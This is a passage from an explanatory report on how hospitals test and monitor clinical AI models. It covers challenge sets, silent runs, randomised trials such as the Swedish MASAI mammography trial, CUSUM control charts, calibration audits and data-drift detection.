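Training or tuning on local data is a more promising common factor. The Indian system was trained partly on data from Indian patients, and the second sepsis model did well at health systems that had tuned or trained it on their own records. None of these studies isolates the effect of local data. Epic also changed the type of model and the definition of sepsis when it introduced local tuning, and the untuned version at Tufts had a per-stay AUROC within the range of the tuned versions.

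Mass General Brigham's model also showed no detectable decline in its weekly scores, but Dutta and colleagues followed it for less than six months. In Kopanitsa's study, most of the fall in AUROC came after that.

The Indian programme also had regular checks, which may partly explain both its good result and why we know about it. A team that grades 400 photographs every quarter can notice and fix a faulty camera or a bad software update. But a company whose checks show a serious decline has less reason to publish the results. Brant and colleagues believe theirs was the first large report of its kind on any approved AI system for eye disease, so there is little to compare it with.

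## Hospital trial runs and randomised trials

Hundreds of hospitals had adopted Epic's sepsis model before the Michigan researchers found that it missed two-thirds of cases. A hospital can look for such weaknesses before its staff rely on a model by testing the model first on a small set of the hospital's own difficult cases, then on live data with the output hidden from staff. Researchers still need a randomised trial to find out whether patients end up healthier, because neither test measures that.

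### A challenge set of local cases

Youssef and colleagues want every hospital to test a model on its own patients, but many hospitals can't label thousands of images. In 2022, Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues, in *The Challenge Dataset*, described a smaller test. It combines ordinary recent cases with uncommon ones on which a mistake seems likely or would be dangerous. The team tried it at Trillium Health Partners, a community health system in Ontario, on commercial software that flags abnormal chest X-rays so that radiologists can read those first. The method has five steps:

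1. State what the model is for, and on which patients.
2. List the kinds of case most likely to expose a serious weakness.
3. Set the lowest acceptable performance for each kind, and calculate how many images the test needs.
4. Collect the images and label them.
5. Score the model, and have a radiologist examine its mistakes.

The third step largely determines how many abnormal images the hospital needs. If a developer reports 95% sensitivity, the hospital needs 19 abnormal images to have a good chance of confirming that the true figure is above 70%. It needs 68 to have the same chance of confirming that the figure is above 85%, and 203 for 90%.

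Trillium's set combined the 250 most recent X-rays with 160 that the team picked out by searching radiologists' reports. The 160 included 40 cases of pneumothorax, half with a chest drain and half without, to test directly for the drain shortcut. The full set of 410 was about 1% of the 40,000 X-rays that Trillium takes each year. Sanayei and colleagues estimated that radiologists could have gathered more than 80% of the set in six months by flagging suitable cases as they worked. They offer 1% a year as a rule of thumb for how fast a set will grow, but haven't checked it at other sites. The number of images a test needs depends on the precision the hospital wants, not on the hospital's size. A hospital that takes 4,000 X-rays a year would still need about 400, a tenth of its annual total.

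On the 250 ordinary X-rays, the software had a sensitivity of 75.2%, compared with the 95.9% its developer had reported. Its specificity was 82.9%, compared with 93.4%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ends at 82.4%, so chance can't explain that gap. Among the X-rays chosen for critical, unusual or solitary findings, the software detected only about half. It also missed an obvious case of air in the centre of the chest, which can be a surgical emergency.

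Some of the gap may come from how the X-rays were labelled. The software looks for ten kinds of abnormality in and around the lungs, while a radiologist may call an X-ray abnormal for another reason, such as a change in the bones. A hospital that planned to move "normal" X-rays to the back of the queue would still need to know about those misses.

### How a silent run works

A challenge set consists of stored images, so it can't expose a fault in the link between the model and the hospital's systems. A silent run can, because the model works on live data. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, give several other names for it, including "silent trial" and "shadow evaluation". The usual sequence is:

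1. Engineers connect the model to the live feed, so that it receives each image or record when it would in real use. They log missing inputs, late inputs and failures to produce a result.
2. The research team stores the predictions where the clinicians treating the patients can't see them.
3. The team collects the outcomes, including those of patients the model did not flag.
4. The team compares the results with limits it fixed beforehand, for example on missed cases, false alarms and calibration.
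5. The hospital decides whether to go ahead, repair the model and repeat the run, or drop it.

The third step usually takes longest. A hospital that expects 90% sensitivity and wants to confirm that sensitivity is above 80% needs 94 patients with the disease, according to Sanayei and colleagues' method. If 2% of patients have the disease, the run must include about 4,700 people, and the team must then wait for their diagnoses.

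### A silent run on children's kidneys

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) gives a detailed example from the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. Some babies have a swollen kidney because urine doesn't drain properly. The swelling often goes away, but some children have an obstruction that needs surgery. The team built a model to identify those children from ultrasound images and ran it silently on clinic patients from August to December 2020.

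| | Kidney scans | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test on stored images | A random fifth of 1,643 | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent run | 523 | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Same scans after a change of file format | 523 | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Second silent run, after retraining | 711 | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

In the first silent run, the model flagged every kidney and ranked them no better than chance. The team had aimed for 90% sensitivity because a missed obstruction would be especially harmful. Flagging every kidney gave the model 100% sensitivity, so it would have passed a test based on sensitivity alone.

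Kwong and colleagues first suspected that differences between the patients explained the model's poor results in the silent run. The children were younger on average than those in the development data (35 weeks compared with 61), and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right. But when the team gave the model each child's age and the side of the kidney, the AUROC rose only to 0.51. The team then noticed that the development images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUROC to 0.84 without retraining.

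The team had used the first run to find and fix the fault, so those children were no longer a fair test. It added their scans to the training data and ran the new model on 202 other patients. The ranking was good again, but the model still flagged nearly half of the kidneys that did not need surgery. The team also treated all 711 scans as independent, although many children had several, so the results are less precise than they appear.

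### What a silent run can and cannot catch

A silent run can catch late inputs and an unfamiliar mix of patients as well as broken data feeds, because the model receives the same inputs and patients as it would in use. Mass General Brigham and Tufts hid the scores of Epic's second sepsis model, so their evaluations were in effect silent runs, and no alert could have influenced which patients counted as having sepsis.

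A silent run can't show how staff will respond. In the Thai clinics, it would have shown how many photographs the system rejected, but not that some nurses would discourage patients from taking part. A team can ask about people's attitudes separately, as Kwong and colleagues did when they surveyed 44 families and found that 68% supported the use of AI in their care.

Published reports of silent runs often omit things the runs could have measured. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such runs from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported technical measures such as AUROC, but far fewer described checking the model's output against what clinicians at the site established about the patients, and those checks varied widely in thoroughness. No formal guidelines exist yet, but Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* describes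 an international project, CANAIRI, that is working on them.

Hospitals can study a model's effect on staff inexpensively by switching it on and off. In *Artificial intelligence for pediatric fracture detection*, an emergency department used AI on alternating days. Specialists or other reviewers revised the doctor's diagnosis the next day in 5.7% of the 262 examinations with AI and 8.6% of the 405 without it. Chance could easily explain the difference. The department would have needed about 1,200 examinations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size. The groups may also have differed in other ways, since examinations without AI included some on days when the system had failed.

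### What randomisation adds

Suppose deaths from sepsis fall in the year after a hospital adopts a model. The model may have saved lives, but the hospital may also have hired more nurses or admitted healthier patients. A randomised trial assigns patients at random to care with or without the model. If the trial is large enough, the two groups will be similar in age, illness and factors that nobody recorded. A difference in outcomes too large to be explained by chance is then due to the model and the way staff used it.

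Researchers can randomise individual patients when staff handle each case separately, as with X-rays. This is harder with ward alerts, because a nurse who learns from alerts about some patients may watch the others more closely. Trials of alerts can randomise whole wards or hospitals instead, but they then need more patients, because patients in the same ward or hospital tend to have similar outcomes and so each adds less information.

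A model helps a patient only if it provides information the doctor didn't have, the doctor acts on it, and the action works. Suppose a model correctly flags 100 patients. Doctors already know about 60 of them and act on half of the other 40 alerts. Treatment helps a quarter of those 20 patients, so five people benefit. Finding 10% more cases would raise that number to 5.5, while acting on all 40 alerts would raise it to 10.

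*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial in which GPT-4 alone scored 92% on written diagnostic cases. Doctors who could use it scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%, and the difference between the two groups was well within chance. Sánchez also cites experiments in which wrong advice from the AI made doctors less accurate, an effect that a test of the model alone would not show.

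More accurate detection may also bring little benefit if the extra findings are minor. In a colonoscopy trial that Sánchez summarises, AI raised the share of patients found to have an adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) from 40.4% to 54.8%, but the gain was mostly in small adenomas. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating AI in Clinical Practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2023) cites a review of 21 colonoscopy trials in which AI helped doctors find more polyps but did not significantly increase detection of advanced adenomas, the ones that matter most.

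### The Swedish mammography trial

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden's breast screening programme. The MASAI trial compared this with a procedure in which software called Transpara marked suspicious areas and scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The trial therefore tested the whole procedure, not the software alone.

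Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of the two procedures. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, which exclude 19 of the women. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last round. Interval cancers include those that the readers missed and fast-growing ones that appeared later. The table also includes the detection rates from an earlier analysis, which Sánchez summarises.

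| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI procedure also cut the number of readings by 44%. That would be valuable in a country short of breast radiologists, even without any gain in detection.

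MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the new procedure was not much worse than the old one. The researchers had decided to accept the new procedure if the data ruled out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The procedure narrowly met the standard, but the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents the result as "fewer missed cancer cases". The count was lower (82 interval cancers compared with 93), but chance could easily produce such a difference.

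The evidence for better detection is stronger. Sensitivity here is the share of diagnosed cancers that were found at screening rather than in the interval before the next screening. It rose mainly because radiologists found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, yet by the end of follow-up, doctors had diagnosed about 8.0 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.8 in the other. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would apparently not have been found within two years. Some may have been dangerous, so that finding them early helped the women, and others may have been overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused illness. The trial data can't show which are which, and Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

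In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), Ignacio Miranda Gómez, who runs a breast imaging unit in Barcelona, points to other limits. The trial took place in one country with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. A programme with less experienced readers might gain more from the software, or might do worse when one of them reads alone.

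### What the trials show together

Han and colleagues found 84 randomised trials of AI in clinical practice published between 2018 and August 2023. The main result was positive in 69 (82%), and AI was significantly worse than clinicians in only one. They suspect that researchers were less likely to publish disappointing results. Most trials took place at a single centre, half had fewer than about 360 patients, and 46 had diagnostic accuracy as their main outcome.

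A recent pooled analysis, *Impact of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems on Diagnostic Accuracy* (2026), found less favourable results. It combined five trials, published from 2021 to 2023, that compared health professionals with and without AI support. The average standardised mean difference, which is the difference between the groups divided by the spread of individual results, was 0.18 in favour of AI (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.36). If results followed a bell curve, a typical result with AI would be better than about 57% of those without it.

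Even that small benefit is uncertain. When the researchers left out the trial with the largest effect, the result was no longer statistically significant. The prediction interval for a new trial ran from −0.24 to 0.60, so AI support could make diagnosis slightly worse in some settings. But the analysis covered only five trials, while Han and colleagues had counted 46 with diagnostic accuracy as the main outcome. Four of the five tested chest X-ray software, and none included the large language models that doctors use now. The analysis is a good reason not to assume that AI support helps, but it is weak evidence of how much any particular product does.

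### How many authorised devices have trial evidence

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (August 2026), Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues found registered prospective trials for 34 (2.5%) of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. Twelve had posted results, and three had a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or quality of life. Radiology had 1,059 devices and only three registered trials.

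The true numbers are probably higher. The team found trial registrations through links on the FDA's summary pages, some of which it couldn't read in full, and didn't search systematically for unregistered studies. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials, which suggests that the method misses many trials run by universities, as MASAI was. However, the paper's table lists four of the 34 as retrospective, although the text describes them all as prospective. The team didn't compare AI devices with other medical devices, so the count doesn't show that AI devices have less evidence.

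An earlier count that used a different method also found few trials. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices that the FDA had cleared by 2023 and found that six reported a randomised trial. A device without this evidence may still help patients, and software that only sharpens an image may not need a trial that counts deaths. But a hospital can't tell how much a device helps patients from its being on the market. In AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, Sebastián Cajas Ordóñez advises buyers to ask for the trial's registration number and main outcome, whether its patients resemble their own, and whom it excluded.

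### Trials of software that keeps changing

Developers can update a model several times during a multi-year trial. Abulibdeh and colleagues, who want many more trials, acknowledge that the tested version may be obsolete by the time a trial ends. The MASAI trial, for example, used version 1.7 of Transpara, and a newer version was available by the time the final results appeared.

One reply is to test the update against the old version on the same images. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 this way. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers the figures were almost the same (44.5% and 45.0%). Under MASAI's procedure, two radiologists would therefore read more of the mammograms that show cancer, so the trial's result probably still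 applies. A hospital would also have to check how many healthy women get the top score, since each of their mammograms needs a second reading. This reply works for modest updates, but not for updates that change what staff see or do.

Researchers can also save trials for the models most likely to succeed. *AI as an intervention* recommends identifying these through silent runs and off-policy evaluation, which uses past records to estimate what would have happened if doctors had followed the model. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose tests on stored data, then a prospective study of at least 500 patients, then an outcome trial of at least 2,000. They also propose change-control plans, in which developers specify future updates in advance. But 2,000 patients would be far too few for some outcomes. At the rates in MASAI, a trial of that size would record about three interval cancers.

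Trials can be useful before they finish. The MASAI researchers published a safety analysis of the first 80,033 women in 2023, more than two years before the final results. Radiologists found at least as many cancers with the AI procedure as without it, with 44% fewer readings.

The objection is strongest for language models, which developers replace within months. Doctors gained almost nothing from GPT-4 in the trial that Sánchez describes. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study of a newer assistant, doctors included the right diagnosis among their first three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The two studies used different cases and ways of working, so the newer model may not explain the better result. The assistant in the second study gave suggestions during the consultation,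 and developers could keep that design when they replace the model.

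## Monitoring a model after release

A hospital's patients, equipment and routines keep changing after a trial ends, so the hospital has to keep checking that its model works. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) recommends methods that factories developed to monitor production. These distinguish ordinary variation, such as a month of unusually hard cases, from a lasting change whose cause someone could find and fix. The most direct methods compare predictions with confirmed outcomes. When outcomes arrive late or cost too much to collect, a hospital can monitor the model's inputs and outputs instead, but these are only indirect evidence of accuracy.

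### How many confirmed cases a check needs

A model that finds 90% of cases will miss two or more of the next ten about a quarter of the time, purely by chance. A hospital that wants to know whether sensitivity has fallen to 80% therefore needs many more than ten cases. To work out how many, it chooses two error rates. Here it accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if sensitivity is still 90%, and wants an 80% chance of an alarm (the power of the test) if sensitivity is now 80%. The usual approximation is:

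n = [ (1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8) ]²

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The numerator is 0.830. Dividing it by 0.1 and squaring the result gives 68.9, so the hospital needs 69 confirmed cases. The hospital would expect the model to miss seven of them and would raise an alarm if it missed about 11 or more.

A hospital that confirms ten cases of the disease a month would need seven months to detect the fall, and by then the model would have missed about 14 patients instead of seven. A smaller fall, to 85%, would take about 253 cases, or more than two years, to detect, while a fall to 60% would take about a month.

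### Control charts and cumulative sums

A hospital that waits for a full batch of cases will be slow to notice a large fall in a model's performance. A control chart avoids this delay by plotting each day's or week's result as it arrives, with limits that mark the normal range. In the simplest version, the Shewhart chart, staff investigate when a single result falls outside the limits, which are often set three standard deviations from the average. This method works well for detecting sudden, large changes.

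A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, is better at detecting small changes that persist, because it adds them up. In 2024, Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, in *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models*, tested the standard version, which keeps two running totals:

S_low = max(0, previous S_low + μ₀ − K − x)

S_high = max(0, previous S_high + x − μ₀ − K)

Here x is the latest result and μ₀ is the normal average. K is an allowance for ordinary variation, typically half a standard deviation. The alarm goes off when either total exceeds a limit, H, typically four standard deviations. Taking the maximum with zero keeps the totals from going negative, so a run of good results can't hide a later fall.

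Suppose a model's weekly specificity normally averages 90% with a standard deviation of two points. K is then one point and H is eight.

| Week | Specificity | 90 − 1 − specificity | S_low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 87% | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 88% | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 86% | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 88% | 1 | 7 |
| 6 | 87% | 2 | 9 (alarm) |

No single week falls below 84%, the three-standard-deviation limit, so a Shewhart chart would have stayed silent.

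Choosing K and H involves a tradeoff between fast detection and few false alarms. Prathapan and colleagues simulated a daily score that fell from 0.86 to 0.83, with a standard deviation (σ) of 0.05, and ran the simulation 1,000 times for each setting.

| K | H | Average delay before the alarm | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6σ | 4σ | 27 days | 404 days |
| 0.6σ | 5σ | 37 days | 1,251 days |
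| 1σ | 4σ | 184 days | 8,197 days |
| 1σ | 5σ | 424 days | 62,519 days |

The fall was only 0.6 standard deviations. With K set at one standard deviation, the chart subtracts more each day than the fall adds, so only a chance run of especially low values can set off the alarm.

The team also applied a noise-reducing filter to mammograms partway through a simulated 120 days, with 100 cancer-free examinations a day. At K = 0.5σ and H = 4σ, the chart detected the change in about three days on average, with 285 days between false alarms. But the change was an improvement in specificity, from 83.7% to 87.6%. The team monitored specificity because the dataset contained too few cancers to monitor sensitivity, which may well have changed too. Detection in three days would require staff to know immediately which women are free of cancer.

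A later study by the same group, *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2026), avoids that assumption by charting the share of mammograms that the model classified as negative, which anyone can calculate the same day. A change of 1.5 standard deviations set off the alarm after five days on average, with 293 days between false alarms. The FDA's *AIM-CU documentation* describes a free tool for planning such a chart. A hospital enters the false-alarm rate it can accept, and the tool returns the settings and the expected delay in detecting a change.

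*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* favors CUSUM over methods that compare one recent window of data with another, because those methods tend to miss small, gradual changes. But a CUSUM chart needs a stable period at the start to establish the normal average. If the model is already doing worse in that period than it did in validation, the average will be set at the worse level, so a hospital should also compare it with the validation result.

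### Calibration checks and random audits

A simple calibration check compares the number of events a model predicted with the number that occurred. If the predicted risks for one month's 1,000 patients add up to 50 deaths and 36 die, the model may be overestimating risk. Chance alone would typically move the count by about seven, and would produce a shortfall of 14 or more only about 2% of the time. One month of data can therefore be enough to detect a large error in the average predicted risk. Estimating the calibration slope takes more data because it depends on how outcomes differ between low-risk and high-risk patients.

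For models that read images, an expert often has to provide the confirmed answer. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers software that would report normal X-rays in the UK without a radiologist. It suggests that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays the software called normal. Waiting for staff to report errors is unlikely to be enough, because they report few problems with medical devices.

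An audit of this kind has to be large to give much reassurance. If radiologists check 300 "normal" X-rays and find no missed disease, up to about 1% of such X-rays could still show disease that was missed. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 X-rays. The Indian retinal programme described earlier graded about 400 random photographs a quarter. At the rate of severe disease in its published results, these would include about 13 severe cases, so collecting 69 severe cases would take about 16 months.

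Where radiologists still read every image, hospitals can check the model's output against the radiologists' reports at no extra cost. A joint statement by five radiology societies, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, recommends this where possible, since hospitals can't measure sensitivity in real time. The weakness of this method is that a radiologist who has seen the model's output may be inclined to agree with it.

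*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) measured how such agreement can change. At each of two NHS trusts, four readers accepted or rejected a commercial product's output on 180 stored chest X-rays, spread over ten sessions in three months. At one trust, agreement stayed at about 72%. At the other, where trainee radiologists fitted the sessions around their normal duties, it rose from about 71% to 83% according to the fitted model (p = 0.02). A hospital that measured accuracy by agreement would have concluded that the product was improving, although nobody had changed it. The readers may have learned when to trust the product or may have stopped questioning it, and the study had no confirmed diagnoses to show which. Radiologists can avoid this ambiguity by reading a random sample of X-rays without seeing the product's output.

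### Label delay and repeated testing

Label delay is the time between a prediction and the confirmed outcome needed to score it. It adds to the time needed to collect enough cases. A model that predicts death within 30 days can't be fully scored until 30 days after its predictions. A cancer missed at screening may not be found for two years, and the hospital may have replaced both the scanner and the model by then.

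The delay can also bias the score. A biopsy may confirm a flagged cancer within two weeks, while a missed cancer may take a year to cause symptoms. If a hospital scores last month's patients today, it will count the cancers the model found but hardly any that it missed, so sensitivity will look close to 100%. To avoid this, the hospital should wait until each patient's follow-up period is over before scoring their case, even if they were diagnosed quickly.

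Feng and colleagues suggest monitoring an earlier outcome for signs of trouble. For a model that predicts 30-day survival, a hospital could check how well the predictions match survival at five days. The earlier outcome doesn't have to be a perfect substitute, because a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary investigation. But this check won't reveal a problem that affects only deaths after day five.

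**Repeated testing.** A test with a 5% false-alarm rate is reasonable if a hospital runs it once. If the hospital runs it on new patients every month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. Using more monitors also increases the number of false alarms. A hospital with 20 independent CUSUM charts, each with a false alarm every 404 days on average, would get one about every 20 days.

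Staff who investigate too many false alarms may start to ignore alarms. Stricter limits reduce false alarms but slow detection. In the sensitivity example, cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise the number of cases needed from 69 to about 107. A hospital can save effort by choosing a few measures whose results would change what it does and using the rest as clues in an investigation.

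### When treatment distorts the score

Successful treatment can make a good model look worse. In the earlier example, preventing illness reduced the apparent positive predictive value from 50% to 20%. Feng and colleagues point out that the more effective a model is, the faster its performance appears to decline.

The most reliable remedy is to withhold the model's output for a few randomly chosen patients and test its predictions on them. This is hard to justify once staff believe the alerts save lives. The alternative is to correct statistically for the effects of treatment, which requires assumptions that a hospital can't fully check.

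*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) identifies when a monitor can ignore the distortion caused by treatment. It considers monitors that compare predicted and observed risks among patients with the same characteristics, not ones that track an overall score. These monitors still work if the records include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome, because untreated patients can then represent similar treated ones. They also work if the distortion stays the same over time, because they are designed to detect changes.

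Neither condition is safe to assume on a busy ward. If doctors treat almost everyone with a high predicted risk, too few untreated high-risk patients will remain to reveal an error. The distortion also changes whenever staff change their behaviour. If staff began to ignore the alerts in the earlier example, more flagged patients would become seriously ill. The positive predictive value would rise from 20% back to 50%, so the chart would show an improvement even though patients had stopped benefiting. Recording whether staff acted on each alert, and how quickly, would help explain such a change.

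### Monitoring without outcomes

The easiest monitor to run counts missing and late inputs, which Kopanitsa linked to worse calibration. For example, engineers can chart the share of predictions made without a recent blood pressure reading, and the delay between taking a reading and entering it in the record. These counts are available immediately and often point to the cause of a problem. A check on file formats would have caught the fault that made the Toronto kidney model flag every scan.

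**Two-sample tests on inputs** check whether recent patients differ from an earlier group by more than chance would explain. For a single measurement such as age, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the point where the two groups' cumulative percentages differ most. If 30% of last year's patients were under 50 and 45% of this month's are, the gap at 50 is 15 points.

To compare many measurements at once, researchers often use the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures the distance between two distributions. Software calculates this distance between the old and new patients' data, then shuffles the patients between the two groups many times and recalculates it each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a distance at least as large as the original, the difference counts as a shift. Images have too many pixels for this to work directly, so a neural network first reduces each one to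 a few hundred numbers.

**Shifts in the model's outputs.** If a model that normally flags 10% of patients starts to flag 15%, the cause may be an outbreak rather than a fault in the model. Luis and colleagues tried to account for changes in the patients by estimating how often a product should report each finding given the patient's age and sex. They raised an alarm if the odds of reporting a finding seemed to have doubled or halved.

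On 898 stored X-rays from one trust, alarms went off for three findings from one product and one from the other. Each chart had a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the team ran charts for every finding in both directions without correcting for the number of tests, so some or all of the four alarms may be due to chance. The team had no results for the 564 X-rays from the other trust because it tried to retrieve the monitoring data after the 30-day storage period had ended. A hospital that investigates a problem months later will need data from before the problem began. Some of the researchers worked for the company that makes the monitoring platform.

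**Accuracy estimated from confidence.** If a model is well calibrated, its own predicted risks can be used to estimate how often it is wrong. In this example, it calls any risk of 50% or more a case of disease:

| Patients | Predicted risk | Model's answer | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | No disease | 3 |
| 30 | 30% | No disease | 9 |
| 10 | 80% | Disease | 2 |

The model should make about 14 errors in 100 patients, so its estimated accuracy is 86%. But this estimate assumes that the model's predicted risks are still accurate, which is what a monitor is supposed to check. If a change that the inputs don't reflect raises the real risk in the middle group to 50%, the model will make 20 errors and its accuracy will fall to 80%, but the estimate will still be 86%. The estimate will also be too high if the model's predictions have become too extreme, as they did in Kopanitsa's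 study.

Guan and colleagues list related signals, including average confidence and how often the model predicts each diagnosis. These can show that the model's behaviour has changed, but not whether its answers have become less accurate.

**Disagreement with other models.** Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) describes a monitor for software that detects bleeding in the brain. It uses a group of models to judge how uncertain the software's answer is, and warns the radiologist about low confidence while the scan is still on the screen. Most other monitors need data from many patients to reveal a problem. But different models tend to make the same mistakes, as Mania and colleagues found with photographs. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of a correct answer than it looks, particularly if they all learned from similar scans.

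Language models need a further check because a supplier can change the model even while the hospital's patients stay the same. Guan and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-4 answered the same radiology exam questions again several months later and chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Some of those differences were probably ordinary variation between runs. To allow for that, a hospital can ask a fixed set of questions several times at the start, then repeat the set every month.

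### Harmless shifts and hidden harm

A change in the inputs matters only if the model is less accurate on the new inputs. If a clinic starts to see more young adults and the model is as accurate on their X-rays as on other patients', a two-sample test may detect a shift although accuracy hasn't changed. Accuracy can also fall while the inputs stay the same, and no test on the inputs can detect that. For example, if a new drug halves the risk of death for patients with the same test results, a model trained before the drug came into use will predict twice the real risk.

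*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) tested drift detection on 239,235 chest X-rays taken from 2016 to 2020 at Trillium Health Partners, the Ontario health system that also tried the challenge set. The monitored model checked for 14 kinds of abnormality. A test that combined compressed images with the model's outputs detected the first wave of covid-19, though with a delay. The model's average AUROC barely changed.

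Kore and colleagues conclude that performance is a poor indicator of data drift. That is true, but a hospital monitors a model mainly to protect patients, and the steady AUROC suggests that the shift did little harm to the model's ranking of those 14 abnormalities. Covid-19 wasn't one of them, so the AUROC didn't measure how well the model handled the new disease. An average can also hide a change in performance on a single abnormality. In a separate simulation, average scores changed by less than 3% while scores for some individual abnormalities changed more.

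The team then created artificial shifts by replacing part of the new sample with one type of patient. The test detected the shift when 5% of the sample was replaced with patients aged 18 to 35, but it took 30% when the replacements were over 65. One possible reason is that young adults made up only 6% of patients, so adding 5% nearly doubled their share. However, the test detected extra inpatients (57% of all patients) more easily than extra outpatients (19%), which rarity can't explain. A hospital therefore can't assume that the test detects shifts equally well for all groups.

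Sample size mattered just as much. With 4,000 images in each group, the test detected a shift when men replaced 40% of the sample, but with 500 it didn't detect even the largest shift in the experiment. A department that takes 100 X-rays a day would need 40 days to collect 4,000, and one that takes ten a day would need more than a year.

Input monitoring can still improve an audit by revealing when the audit sample no longer matches the hospital's patients. A hospital might check 90 men and ten women each month because 90% of its patients used to be men. If the model is right for 95% of men and 80% of women, the audit will show 93.5% accuracy. If 90% of patients are now women, real accuracy is 81.5%, but the audit will still show 93.5% until someone notices the change and updates the sample.

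### Updating a model at seven hospitals

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, used detected shifts in the data to decide when to retrain a model. Their data covered 143,049 patients on general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals from 2010 to August 2020. The model predicted each day whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. They trained it on data up to 2018 and simulated its use after that, so no clinician saw the predictions.

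The monitor applied a two-sample test to the outputs of a network trained on the original data, without using outcomes. It detected differences between age groups, between academic and community hospitals, and between patients admitted from nursing homes and other patients. It also detected changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests, BNP (used for heart failure) and D-dimer (used for blood clots). It found no shift between men and women, or after two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, which detects heart damage.

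Some of the detected shifts reduced the model's performance. The AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with nervous system diseases after the change in BNP testing, and by 0.16 for those with digestive diseases after the change in D-dimer testing. A simple count of the tests ordered might have revealed both changes and would have been easier to explain to the hospital's staff.

The time window affected what the monitor could detect. A comparison of the whole pandemic period with earlier data showed no shift, but a rolling 14-day window showed one in April 2020, during the first wave. Averaging over a long period can hide a short disturbance, though a short window contains fewer patients.

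When the test detected a shift, the team retrained the model on recent patients. This worked better than retraining at fixed intervals, and better than leaving the model unchanged during the pandemic (p = 0.007). The best version used the previous 60 days of data. The paper reports a gain of 0.44 in AUROC over the unchanged model. That an improvement occurred is more credible than its reported size, which is hard to accept as an absolute change because the unchanged model would then have scored no more than 0.56. The team also compared many windows, thresholds and sample sizes, apparently on the same 18 months of data used to report the benefit, so the chosen settings may do less well in another period.

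### A stress test for CT lung-nodule software

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Soliman, 2026) proposes a test that community hospitals could run on public scans. The hospital degrades the scans in controlled ways to imitate different scanner settings, then measures how many nodules (small, round growths in the lung) the software still finds. The pilot used 21 scans containing 126 nodules that at least three of four radiologists had marked.

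| Scans | Nodules found | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 57 | 45.2% |
| Noise added to imitate a lower dose (milder version) | 53 | 42.1% |
| Noise added to imitate a lower dose (stronger version) | 52 | 41.3% |
| Slices thickened to 3 mm | 52 | 41.3% |
| Slices thickened to 5 mm | 33 | 26.2% |

The 5 mm slices clearly caused the largest drop at every alarm threshold tested. Thick slices blur small nodules into the surrounding tissue. The other differences amount to four or five nodules and could be due to chance.

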